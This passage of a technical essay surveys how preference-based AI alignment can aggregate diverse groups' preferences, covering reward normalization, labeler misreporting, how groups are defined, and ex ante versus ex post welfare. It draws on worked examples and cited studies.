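A group can also have a low ceiling through bad luck. If developers have so little data in a dialect that even a model trained only for its speakers would serve them badly, those speakers have almost no shortfall. The rule then gives them no more priority than people who refuse to be satisfied. It also requires estimating the best model for each group, and its results still depend on the units of reward.

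**Normalized ranges.** Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out in *Policy Aggregation* that a person's behavior can't reveal the zero or unit of their reward function. They show how to rescale every reward function so that a person's worst possible policy scores 0 and their best scores 1. This removes both arbitrary choices, but treats every group as if it had the same amount at stake. In the example, it multiplies the small group's score differences by 20 and the large group's by 1.4.

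The result also depends on which models set the ends of the range. If the developer adds a fifth model that writes gibberish, and both groups score it at −1, the rule selects Model 1 instead of Model 2, even though nobody would use the fifth model.

Developers often normalize rewards in reinforcement learning for technical reasons, and they may not notice that this changes how much each group's preferences count. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) combines different kinds of reward, such as yes-or-no checklist items and continuous scores. Before training, it measures each reward's mean and standard deviation on the starting model's answers and keeps those numbers fixed, so the scale doesn't shift as the model changes. But *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) warns that dividing each reward by its own spread changes its effective weight and can change which outputs rank highest. *Personalized Group Relative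 Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* points out that normalizing all groups together can favor groups whose rewards vary more.

Alamdari and colleagues avoid units by using only each person's ranking of the possible policies. One of their rules lets any group veto a share of the policies equal to its share of the population. A group of 1% could block only policies that it ranks in its bottom 1%, which seems about right for a group that dislikes everything. The method requires a precise description of all possible policies, which is feasible for small decision problems but not for a language model.

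Rankings also leave out how much is at stake. In the 1950s, Arrow proved that no rule based only on rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Blackorby and Bossert argue that the most promising way around this result is to compare people's well-being.

Another rule is to set a minimum score that every group must reach, then choose the model with the highest weighted sum among those that qualify. Above this floor, a hard-to-please group has only the influence its weight gives it. In the example, a floor of 0.07 rules out Model 1, and Model 2 has the highest sum of the rest. But a floor of 0.30 rules out every model, because none can satisfy the small group that well. *Projection Optimization* lets each group have its own threshold, which avoids this problem but gives groups a reason to ask for high thresholds.

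A floor works better if it measures something a developer can check, such as whether the model understands a group's dialect and gives its speakers correct medical information. Such a floor protects people the model serves badly without guaranteeing that everyone will like its answers. This is close to Rawls's reason for using primary goods. It also addresses Arrow's objection, because meeting the same standard for every group may take more data and effort for some than for others.

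### Limits on which preferences count

Some preferences arguably shouldn't count at all. *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) describes a man who would rather not read a certain book, but wants even more strongly that a particular woman not read it. If only the strength of a desire matters, his wish about her reading counts for more than his wish about his own. Sen and Williams suggest that a thing might have value only if someone desires it, without its value depending on how strong the desire is. Cohen considers people who enjoy discriminating against others, and suggests that those who want to equalize welfare could count only inoffensive welfare.

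If the 1% in the example scored models low for being polite to an ethnic minority, a developer could reasonably disregard those scores and choose Model 1. But developers often can't tell why people prefer an answer. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that comparisons don't record people's reasons or separate their personal preferences from their views about the public good.

Developers can restrict a model's answers more easily than people's motives for choosing them. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that models should be competent, accurate, honest and lawful even when people prefer otherwise, and should adapt to different values only within those limits. A false answer would then lose even if every group liked it. This restriction is sensible but wouldn't help with most hard-to-please groups. A group that finds every answer too long isn't asking for anything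 false or unlawful, and Kazeev and Phan leave such trade-offs open.

Zhong and colleagues' method takes the set of admissible preferences as an input, so someone has to choose that set before training. A developer who excludes a group's preferences should be able to explain to that group's members why.

### Exaggeration

Normalizing the scores prevents people from gaining influence by multiplying all their scores, but they still have an incentive to exaggerate some of them. In the example with four models, the small group could claim to find Model 2 as bad as Model 1. The normalized maximin rule would then choose Model 3, which the group prefers to Model 2.

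People can exaggerate in comparisons too, by always choosing one answer when they only slightly prefer it. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that people can gain by misreporting under both MaxMin-RLHF and Zhong and colleagues' cautious version of the utilitarian sum. Under the second method, a single dishonest labeler can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care a great deal about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody.

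Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that a method with $k$ labelers, none of whom can ever gain by lying, can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best achievable average welfare. Their proof uses the classic result that a voting rule under which no voter can ever gain by lying must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

One proposed compromise fits a separate reward function for each labeler and takes the median of the labelers' weights on each feature, with an allowance for uncertainty. Suppose five labelers give a feature weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The mean is 4 and the median is 3. If the last labeler claims a weight of 1,000 instead, the mean rises to 202 but the median stays at 3. If a model can adjust each feature independently, and some other assumptions hold, labelers have little to gain from lying, and the method approaches the best average as the number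 of labelers and the amount of data increase.

The median would also stay at 3 if the weight of 1,000 were sincere. A developer who uses the median to limit exaggeration therefore also limits the influence of a small group with an urgent need.

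## Who counts as a group

Medians and normalized scores change how much each group counts, but someone must first decide who the groups are, and that decision can determine which answer is chosen.

Suppose the small group in the running example has two halves, each with 10% of the users. Both halves value X at 0.10 and Y at 0.45. One half values Z at 1.00 and the other values it at 0.10, so the small group's average for Z is still 0.55. The table shows each rule's winner and its score before and after a developer treats the halves as separate groups.

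| Rule | Two groups | Three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, weighted by head count | X (0.74) | X (0.74) |
| Sum, equal weight per group | Y (0.575) | Z (0.55) |
| Nash welfare, weighted by head count | Y (0.64) | Y (0.64) |
| Maximin | Z (0.55) | Y (0.45) |

Two of the four rules now pick a different answer, although nobody's preferences changed. Maximin no longer picks Z because the group average had hidden people who value it at 0.10. Equal weight per group also changes its pick, because the split raises the former small group's share of the total weight from one half to two thirds. The head-count sum is the average over all users however the developer sorts them, so no split can affect it. Nash welfare still picks Y, but its score for Z falls from 0.55 to 0.49. With head-count weights, a split that reveals inequality lowers an answer's score under every power mean with an exponent below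 1.

If a developer puts everyone in one group, maximin picks the answer with the highest average satisfaction, as a utilitarian would. If every user is a separate group, it picks the answer that leaves the least satisfied user as satisfied as possible.

### Demographic labels

Putting people in one group does little harm if they want much the same thing. *GRASP* (2023) tests whether they do by dividing the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with outsiders. Both are measured on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. A ratio above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders. The paper applied the test to DICES-350, a dataset in which 104 American raters judged whether 350 chatbot conversations were safe.

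| Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Latine | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men look like a group, but White raters as a whole do not. White men called conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe. White women agreed more with raters outside their group than with each other. A developer who checked only race, or only gender, would have missed this. The sample had 9 White men and 16 White women, so it is better evidence that a demographic category can contain differing subgroups than that these subgroups exist elsewhere.

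The paper also examined 4,309 raters from eight world regions who judged whether social media posts were offensive. Six of the regions had ratios clearly above 1, but the differences were small in absolute terms. North Americans' agreement was 0.143 with each other and 0.110 with everyone else.

Traits may also matter only for certain texts. *Who and What?* (2026) looked for annotator traits and features of wording that predict such judgments. Concern about care, a moral attitude rather than a demographic trait like age or gender, was the only trait that had an effect by itself in both halves of the annotators. About 40% of the effects that replicated were combinations of a trait with particular wording. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that differences between demographic groups mattered less than the content of the tweets they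 labeled.

Those studies concern safety and offensiveness. To study preferences between chatbots, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compare 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. Age therefore looks like the most useful of the three labels, but many of the lower-ranked models were nearly tied, so a small difference in preferences could move one of them several places.

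### Countries

Country is another common way to define a group. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared language models' answers with those of people in the European Social Survey. The models matched Swedes best and Bulgarians worst, and that gap was larger than the gap within any single social or demographic factor. In blind tests reported in *PLURAL* (2026), people preferred a model aligned with cultural values to the standard one 72% of the time in India and 71% in Japan. The figure for Brazil was 58%, which could be due to chance.

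Still, a model trained on a country's average preference would fail many of its people. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). Participants chose among answers to everyday questions, which were written to express traditional or secular values, or to emphasize security or self-expression. Every country had a substantial number of people in each of the four combinations of these values.

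### Clusters and individuals

A developer can instead group people by their choices, as the clustering step in MaxMin-RLHF does. This requires several comparisons from each person. Suppose a population splits 50–50 between two answers. Everyone may be indifferent, or half may always want one answer and half the other. One comparison per person can't distinguish these cases. If each person compares the answers twice, their two choices match half the time in the indifferent population and every time in the divided one.

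*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies whether disagreement reflects lasting differences or ties that a forced choice conceals. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes one remedy, collecting richer feedback than a choice between two answers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that even two comparisons from the same person allow a partial correction that moves DPO closer to maximizing average reward.

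The answers people compare must also differ in ways they care about. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a grieving user who wants spiritual comfort. If the model drafts only secular replies, comparing them can't reveal that preference. When they sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

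Treating each individual as a group avoids hidden subgroups but leaves very little data for each. *EXACT* (2026) reports a test of reward models fitted to individual users with about 20 comparisons each. These reward models predicted 50% to 59% of choices correctly, depending on the underlying language model, when guessing would get 50%. The test covered only ten users from PRISM, a dataset of 1,500 people's conversations with chatbots. *Drift* (2025) notes that PRISM has at most 50 examples per person, too few to build a reliable individual reward model. Even one person's preferences vary by situation. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that someone may want one kind of answer while casually exploring a topic and another when making a critical decision.

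The best test of individual training so far found a small benefit. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years for a blind comparison of four models. One model represented each user as a personal mixture of components shared by all users, so it could learn from similar people. The table shows how often participants liked each model's opening answer best.

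| Model | Chosen |
|---|---|
| Trained on the user's own past ratings | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's pooled ratings | 28.5% |
| Generic model | 22.0% |
| Given a description of the user in its prompt | 17.7% |

After full conversations, participants rated the individually trained model 65 out of 100 on average, only 1.5 points above the pooled one. Models that were told only demographic facts, such as age and gender, averaged 52. Models with a description in the prompt wrote shorter answers, which accounted for much of their disadvantage, so the gap is weaker evidence against demographic labels than it seems.

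### People who belong to several groups

A user can belong to several groups at once, such as women, parents and beginners. Petrova and colleagues handled this by estimating separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics and adding them together. This makes good use of limited data but cannot capture a taste found only among, say, older Democrats. Training separately for every combination could capture such a taste, but ten groups have up to 1,024 combinations, and many would have hardly any members.

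Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), the method that Brodkey and colleagues propose, trains one group-conditioned model for any list of overlapping groups. It applies to one prompt with a fixed set of possible answers. For each group, the algorithm keeps a "specialist", which is a set of probabilities for the answers, and gives it a weight. Each round has four steps:

1. A user arrives, and the algorithm mixes the specialists for all of that user's groups, favoring those with higher weights.
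2. It draws one answer from the mixture and another at random from the rest, and the user picks the better one.
3. Each of those specialists shifts probability toward the winner and away from the loser, within a KL limit around the reference model.
4. A specialist's weight rises if it favored the winner over the loser more strongly than the mixture did.

The final model averages the mixtures from every round.

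A model that tailors its answers can do well by every overlapping group at once, because each answer goes to one user. For example, giving an older woman an answer she likes helps both older users and women. A single compromise model can't tailor its answers this way.

For each group, Brodkey and colleagues compare the model with the best fixed mixture of answers for that group. They measure the chance that members prefer the fixed mixture minus the chance that they prefer the model's answer. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this margin is at most

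$$8\sqrt{\frac{RH}{Tp_k}} + 8\,\frac{RH}{Tp_k}$$

for all groups simultaneously. Here $T$ is the number of users sampled and $p_k$ is the group's share of the population, so $Tp_k$ is the expected number of sampled members. $R$ is the number of answers minus one, and $H$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Once a group has many sampled members, quadrupling their number roughly halves the bound.

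The constants are large, however. With four answers, six groups, 430 sampled members in the smallest group and 95% confidence, the bound for that group is about 2.6. A margin cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Lowering it to 0.1 would take nearly 200,000 sampled members.

The method also limits each group's distortion. Distortion here is the average satisfaction the group would get from its best fixed mixture, divided by the average satisfaction it gets from the model. With enough data, every group's distortion stays within the limit that Gölz and colleagues proved for a whole population. If a group's members share a favorite answer and the KL limit allows the model to always give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. Groups whose members agree therefore get a much stronger guarantee than groups drawn arbitrarily.

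Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people who rated their own expertise from 1 to 4, parents, and people who mainly work from home. Each person in the training data supplied one simulated comparison, and the coffee they had rated higher always won. The researchers measured satisfaction using other people's ratings. They compared GLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for one mixture that no other mixture beats across the whole population.

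| Method | Average worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 |
| No training, all coffees equally likely | 1.12 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 |

A distortion of 1.08 means a group gets about 93% of the satisfaction its best fixed mixture would provide, while 1.28 means 78%. Both methods that ignored the groups did worse for their worst-off group than serving coffee at random, because they favored coffees that were popular overall. GLHF also beat random service, but only by 0.04.

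This comparison favors GLHF because the researchers had explored the data beforehand and deliberately included three groups whose tastes ran against the population's. The result shows what a developer can gain by knowing which groups differ, but a developer with a typical set of labels might gain much less. A second test, using ratings that an AI model generated for six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", gave 1.07 for GLHF and 1.36 for the Nash method. Neither test involved training a language model.

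A model can do fairly well for every listed group but worse for the population as a whole. Suppose users come in three equally common kinds, P, Q and R, and all of them value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0. One group contains P and Q, and the other contains Q and R. A model that gives A to Q and B to P and R has an average value of 1/2 in each group but only 1/3 overall, because both groups include Q. Adding a group that contains everyone would show the lower average.

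### Methods that need no group labels

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, define a group as everyone who shares a favorite answer. They want a model to give each answer about as often as people favor it. Their method uses only pooled comparisons and relies on the fact that people choose their favorite over any other answer, so the share of people who favor an answer cannot exceed its lowest vote share against any alternative. The method gives each answer a probability proportional to this upper limit.

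In the original running example, 80% of people rank the answers X, Y, Z and 20% rank them Z, Y, X. The upper limits are 0.8 for X, 0.2 for Y and 0.2 for Z, so the model gives X two thirds of the time and Y and Z a sixth each. Y gets a sixth although nobody ranks it first, because the comparisons would give the same percentages if 60% of people ranked the answers X, Y, Z, 20% ranked them X, Z, Y, and 20% ranked them Y, Z, X. In that case, 20% would rank Y first and nobody would rank Z first.

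No method can recover the true shares from pooled comparisons, but this one gives both groups in the example at least 83% of their proportional share. It also limits manipulation, since a group with 20% of the population cannot push its favorite above 60% by misreporting its preferences.

Proportionality lowers average approval. Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. Its most proportional version gave every movie at least 49% of its fair share, while standard RLHF gave some movies no chance. But its recommendations beat a random movie only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF. The drop was smaller when they trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on preferences about writing style. The win rate was 84.0%, compared with 84.8% under DPO, and the guaranteed fraction was 50%, compared with 38%.

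The method uses only people's favorites, so Y gets no credit for being everyone's second choice. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) keeps more information about people's preferences by learning a collection of reward functions. If 70% of annotators prefer one answer to another, about 70% of the functions should score that answer higher. A fairly small collection can come close to matching all of these percentages, but a match does not show which people hold which combination of views.

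### Who draws the lines

Researchers often define groups for practical reasons. *DICES Dataset* (2023) limited the number of demographic categories to save recruitment time and increase statistical power. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) let participants describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words, since no fixed list fits everyone, but then sorted the descriptions into categories for analysis. Some developers record no demographic labels. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that Anthropic's widely used helpfulness and harmlessness data lack the information needed to compare demographic groups.

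Who gets to choose matters even when each person has one vote. In an experiment on the PRISM data, researchers drew different sets of participants, let each set pick the model it rated highest, and measured how much everyone else liked the result. When 100 White Americans chose, average satisfaction in the American sample tended to be higher than when a representative 100 chose, but non-White participants were worse off.

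Asking the affected people to define the groups does not remove the conflict, because the same split can help some of them and hurt others. Under maximin, recognizing the two halves in the split example as separate groups raises the value for the half that dislikes Z from 0.10 to 0.45 and lowers it for the half that loves Z from 1.00 to 0.45. With equal weight per group, the half that loves Z gains from the split and the other half loses.

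People seem to prefer stating their wishes to having a system infer them. On average, participants in Kirk and colleagues' study rated the acceptability of personalization at 74 out of 100 when it used their own ratings and stated preferences, and at 53 when it inferred preferences from things like demographics or chat history. Letting users say which groups they belong to would respect this preference better than assigning them a profile. With maximin or equal weights per group, a developer should also split and merge the groups in several plausible ways before training. If regrouping changes the winner, the developer needs a reason for the chosen grouping that would persuade the people it disadvantages.

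## Fair on average or fair in every answer

Even when everyone agrees on the groups, a welfare function can give the same model two different scores, because a language model draws its answers at random. It may answer a question with one group's favorite response and, a minute later, with the other's. Ex ante welfare averages each group's reward over the possible answers and then applies the welfare function. Ex post welfare applies the function to each answer and then averages the results:

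$$W_{\text{ex ante}} = W\big(\mathbb{E}[r_1],\dots,\mathbb{E}[r_n]\big), \qquad W_{\text{ex post}} = \mathbb{E}\big[W(r_1,\dots,r_n)\big].$$

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) shows that a policy can be fair on average but unfair every time it runs. Suppose a policy tosses a coin to decide which of two users gets 1 and which gets 0. Each user expects 0.5, so the Nash welfare (here the square root of the product) of their expected rewards, the ex ante measure, is 0.5. But one user always gets nothing, so the average Nash welfare across runs, the ex post measure, is 0. Another policy gives both users slightly less than 0.5 every time, so its Nash welfare is just under 0.5 on both measures. The coin toss therefore scores slightly higher ex ante but much lower ex post. Fan and colleagues use the ex post measure to avoid calling a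 policy fair if it is unfair every time it runs.

### Why the ex post figure is never higher

The sum, Nash welfare, maximin and the power means between them are all concave. This means that the welfare of the average of two outcomes is at least as high as the average of their welfares. Jensen's inequality extends this to any number of outcomes:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[W(r_1,\dots,r_n)\big] \;\le\; W\big(\mathbb{E}[r_1],\dots,\mathbb{E}[r_n]\big).$$

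Maximin uses the lowest reward any group receives for each answer, which is never above a particular group's reward for that answer. The average of these lowest rewards therefore cannot exceed any group's average, including the lowest average.

The utilitarian sum is linear, so the two sides are always equal. A utilitarian cares about the total satisfaction the answers provide, not whether each answer satisfies both groups a little or the answers satisfy them in turn.

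An example from Zhong and colleagues, in which pooling hides the compromise, illustrates this. Two equal groups value answer A at (1, 0), B at (0.5, 0.5) and C at (0, 1). Maximin and Nash welfare give the same figures here.

| Policy | Average | Nash welfare, ex ante | Nash welfare, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

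If a model must always give the same answer to a prompt, B is the only winner under Nash welfare or maximin. Zhong and colleagues' main results on welfare functions cover only such deterministic models. But a group's value is an average over sampled answers, so a model that gives A half the time and C half the time ties ex ante with one that always gives B.

In training, the KL penalty breaks the tie, sometimes against the compromise answer, B. Suppose the reference model gives A 45% of the time, B 10% and C 45%, so each group's expected reward is 0.5. The two groups' rewards for each answer add up to 1, so neither group can gain without the other losing. The reference model is therefore already optimal under ex ante Nash welfare or maximin, and training should leave it unchanged. Under ex post Nash welfare, B has a reward of 0.5, while A and C have 0. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the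 optimal model then gives B about 94% of the time.

### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that lotteries have a value that Harsanyi's theorem leaves out. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes his example. A government has one indivisible good to give to Ann or Bob, who have equal claims to it. If giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob, then Harsanyi's premise that the moral ranking obeys expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin is exactly as good as giving it to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

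Diamond's objection is about inequality before the toss, and it counts against using expected utility theory for the moral ranking. It differs from the worry about the "split" toss in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem, which was about inequality after the toss and counts against ex ante Pareto.

Ex post Nash welfare and maximin don't capture Diamond's judgment either, since both are 0 with or without the toss. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) points out that the judgment can't be captured by any theory that values each final outcome without regard to its probability and then combines those values.

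Harsanyi rejected the idea that lotteries make a decision fairer. He added in 1975 that even if they did, birth is already a lottery, and he asked why a government's lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Epstein and Segal agree that a second draw adds nothing after a fair first one. But Harsanyi's reply works only if we think of being born into a particular group as a draw in which everyone had an equal chance.

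Another objection is that someone who favors lotteries could never stop tossing the coin. If a toss is better than giving the good to Ann, another toss still seems better after Ann has won. Epstein and Segal answer that Bob has now had his chance, so the two no longer have equal claims.

Their own example shows that this requires a welfare function that takes past tosses into account. Two people can share two units of money, but only one of them can have a health benefit worth 10. One unit of money is worth 2 to either person, and two units are worth 3. The plan that maximizes the product of expected utilities is to toss a coin for the health benefit and split the money equally, so each person expects 7. Once the coin has landed, a planner who maximizes the product again would give all the money to the loser, since $10 \times 3$ is more than $12 \times 2$. To keep to the original plan, the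 planner must switch to maximizing $u_1u_2 + 12u_1 + 2u_2$, where person 1 is the winner. Splitting the money then scores 172, and giving it all to the loser scores 156.

The philosopher John Broome suggested including the fairness of the process in the description of the outcome. Getting a kidney after a fair draw would then be a different outcome from getting it through favoritism, and preferring the draw could be consistent with expected utility theory. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this but say it leaves open how to redescribe outcomes, and whether that is possible without contradiction. Broome's approach wouldn't work with standard reward models, because they score the text of a prompt and an answer, and that text is the same whether or not the process behind it was fair.

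Lotteries also have critics who care about equality. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) summarizes an argument by Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve that what matters is whether people would agree once the uncertainty is gone. Two lotteries can look equally good to everyone beforehand even when only one could leave somebody very badly off.

I think both sides are partly right. A coin toss between A and C seems fairer than always giving A, and always giving B seems fairer than the toss. Ex ante Nash welfare gives the toss the same score as always B, while ex post Nash welfare gives it the same score as always A. Averaging the two measures ranks all three in the right order, with scores of 0 for always A, 0.25 for the toss and 0.5 for always B.

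Lotteries can also remove the incentive to exaggerate. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, study how to choose one location for people who each want it close to them. Suppose the location is an answer's length, and people want between 100 and 500 words. The midpoint, 300 words, is at most 200 words from anyone's ideal, but the person who wants 500 could claim to want 900 and move the midpoint to 500. Tossing a coin between the shortest and longest requests gives everyone an expected distance of 200 words, and nobody can reduce their expected distance by lying. But whichever way the coin lands, someone ends up 400 words from their ideal.

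This advantage disappears when people disagree about many features at once. Barak and Talgam-Cohen prove that as the number of dimensions grows, no honest lottery can guarantee much better than twice the lowest possible worst-case distance on either measure. Always following the same person's request already guarantees that factor of two. Answers from a language model differ in many ways, so a lottery is unlikely to solve the problem of exaggeration for them.

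### Which measure existing methods use

MaxMin-RLHF is ex ante because it raises the lowest group average. Brodkey and colleagues' method is also ex ante, because it scores the model by each group's expected satisfaction.

Other methods combine the groups' scores for each answer. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* does this with its exponential family, as do Bakker and colleagues when they rank draft statements. *APPA* also scores each answer separately, though its weights depend on each group's past average. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), which studies when AI tools should ask users for more information, explicitly measures welfare over realized outcomes. Two methods that are both described as maximizing Nash welfare, or both as maximizing the minimum, can therefore rank models differently.

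The ex post version is easier to add to ordinary preference training. The welfare function turns the groups' scores for an answer into one number, which a standard reinforcement learning program can use as the reward. The ex ante version needs new estimates of each group's average score as the model changes.

When satisfaction builds up over many steps, ex post welfare becomes harder to maximize than ex ante welfare. Fan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always come arbitrarily close to the highest ex post Nash welfare, assuming a standard conjecture in computer science, while the ex ante version has an efficient solution. Their proof uses a system that hands out items one at a time, where the best recipient of the next item depends on who received the earlier ones. An assistant that shops for a household should likewise consider who got their favorite dessert last week.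 Fan and colleagues' algorithm therefore keeps a running total of each user's rewards and chooses the action with the highest estimated welfare, counting both past and future rewards.

### One answer or hundreds

A group value averages over prompts as well as answers, so a model can look fair ex ante without randomizing its answers. Suppose half of all questions are about health and half are about law. A model always gives the first group's favorite answer on health, with values of (1, 0), and the second group's favorite on law, with values of (0, 1). Both group values are 0.5. Requiring a deterministic model rules out the coin toss between A and C but still allows this model.

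A developer can separate the two kinds of averaging by applying the welfare function to each prompt's expected rewards. Jensen's inequality puts the result between the other two measures:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[W(r)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[W(\mathbb{E}_y[r])\big] \;\le\; W\big(\mathbb{E}_{x,y}[r]\big).$$

Under Nash welfare, the three figures are 0, 0 and 0.5 for the model that divides up the topics, and 0, 0.5 and 0.5 for a model that tosses a coin on every prompt.

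Averaging across prompts makes sense for someone who asks many minor questions on both topics. It doesn't help a member of the second group who only asks about health, because other people receive the gains on law.

Random variation between answers to the same prompt matters most to someone who asks once and acts on the answer, such as a tenant with an eviction notice. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (Igarashi and Oh, 2026) gives an extreme example of how far actual outcomes can differ from the average. One fisher gets two fishing grounds that reliably yield 10 tons in total. The other gets an unexplored ground with a 1% chance of 1,000 tons and a 99% chance of nothing. Both expect 10 tons, but the chance that neither will envy the other afterward is below 1%.

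It also matters whether both groups receive the same randomly chosen answer. A published summary of a dispute is a single text, so if it favors one group, the other loses. In private chats, the model chooses separately for each user. If 1,000 people from each group ask the same question and the model picks A or C with equal probability each time, about 500 people in each group get the answer they want. The groups end up almost equal, but about half of the people in each get nothing. Answer B would have given all 2,000 people 0.5.

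Igarashi and Oh note that the expected product of people's utilities equals the product of their expected utilities when those utilities are independent. For one person from each group, both measures are 0.25 if each person gets a separate toss. If they share a toss, the product of expected utilities (ex ante) is still 0.25, but the expected product (ex post) is 0.

Ex post welfare is therefore better for texts that everyone shares. For private answers to serious questions, a developer should look at individual users' results as well as group averages. Ex ante welfare is adequate for minor, frequent choices such as tone, and a user who dislikes a private answer can usually generate another.

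### A fair lottery over consensus statements

In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) use lotteries over statements for the Habermas Machine's task of writing a statement for people who disagree. They look for a lottery in the ex ante core, which means that no coalition could do better by taking its proportional share of the probability and assigning it to statements it prefers.

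Suppose four of five people value only statement A and the fifth values only statement C. Always choosing A is not in the core, because the fifth person could use a one-fifth share to get C 20% of the time. A lottery that chooses A 80% of the time and C 20% of the time is in the core. It also has the highest Nash welfare, and any lottery that maximizes Nash welfare is always in the core.

Blair and Larson represent each participant by a language model, which they can prompt with the person's written opinion. The probability that this model gives a statement serves as the person's utility. Their method has four steps:

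1. Build a tree of possible statements, with a few options for each next token (a word or part of a word).
2. Calculate each participant's utility for every complete statement.
3. Find the lottery over statements with the highest ex ante Nash welfare.
4. Write the statement one token at a time, drawing each token in proportion to the lottery's total probability for the statements that continue that way.

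In tests with artificial participants and trees of 81 statements, no coalition could improve on the Nash lottery, however polarized the participants were. When polarization was high, coalitions could improve greatly on the single statement with the highest total utility, and could more easily improve on a lottery with equal probabilities. These results confirm the theorem but don't show that people would accept the Nash lottery.

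The method also becomes impractical for longer texts, because 50 tokens with three options each allow about $7\times10^{23}$ statements. Choosing tokens in blocks reduces this number, but the guarantee then covers only the remaining statements. Blair and Larson prove that the loss in Nash welfare can be arbitrarily large.

Using probabilities as utilities may also favor one-sided statements. If a participant's model assigns each of ten words in a compromise half the probability it assigns the words in that person's favorite statement, the compromise has only 1/1,024 of the favorite's utility. A coin toss between two opponents' favorites would then score far higher than a compromise both could accept.

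Many uses need a single statement, so Blair and Larson also searched for the one best for the least satisfied participant. They measured satisfaction by perplexity, which is lower when a participant's model assigns the text a higher probability. The table shows the least satisfied participant's perplexity, averaged over three scenarios.

| Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Beam search, which keeps the four best partial statements at each step | 2.87 |
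| Looking four tokens ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure with a prompted model | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 |

The comparison favors the two search methods because they optimized the same kind of score the researchers used to judge them. The original Habermas Machine also used a different language model, which may explain its high perplexity. No participants rated the new statements. In a separate test with 42 people's opinions on abortion, a statement's likelihood under a person's model correlated only fairly weakly with that person's agreement. Blair and Larson recommend using the statements as material for further discussion rather than as binding decisions.

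## What can be guaranteed from limited comparisons

A developer can apply a welfare function only to estimated rewards, and the estimates for a small group come from few comparisons. How much an error matters depends on the function. In the running example, answer X is worth 0.10 to the small group, whose weight is 0.2. Suppose the reward model estimates this value as 0.17 instead. X's weighted sum rises by 0.014 and its lowest value by 0.07, and neither change affects which answer is selected. But X's Nash welfare rises from 0.58 to 0.645, just above Y's 0.641, so Nash welfare now selects the answer that serves the small group worst.

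### Learning one group's tastes from the others

Zhong and colleagues proved limits on how much such errors can reduce welfare. They describe each answer by $d$ numbers, such as the features a language model computes from it, and assume that a group's reward is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. Learning a group's reward separately requires estimating $d$ weights from that group's comparisons alone, and $d$ is often in the thousands.

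Their method assumes that groups differ along only $k$ underlying traits, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. One trait might combine hundreds of features into something like formality. Everyone's comparisons help to identify the traits, and each group then needs only $k$ weights of its own. The method has four steps:

1. Fit the traits and all the groups' weights together, so that the recorded choices are as probable as possible.
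2. Around each group's estimated reward, draw a confidence set containing every reward that the data leave plausible.
3. For each candidate policy, find the lowest welfare that any combination of plausible rewards would give.
4. Choose the policy for which this lowest figure is highest.

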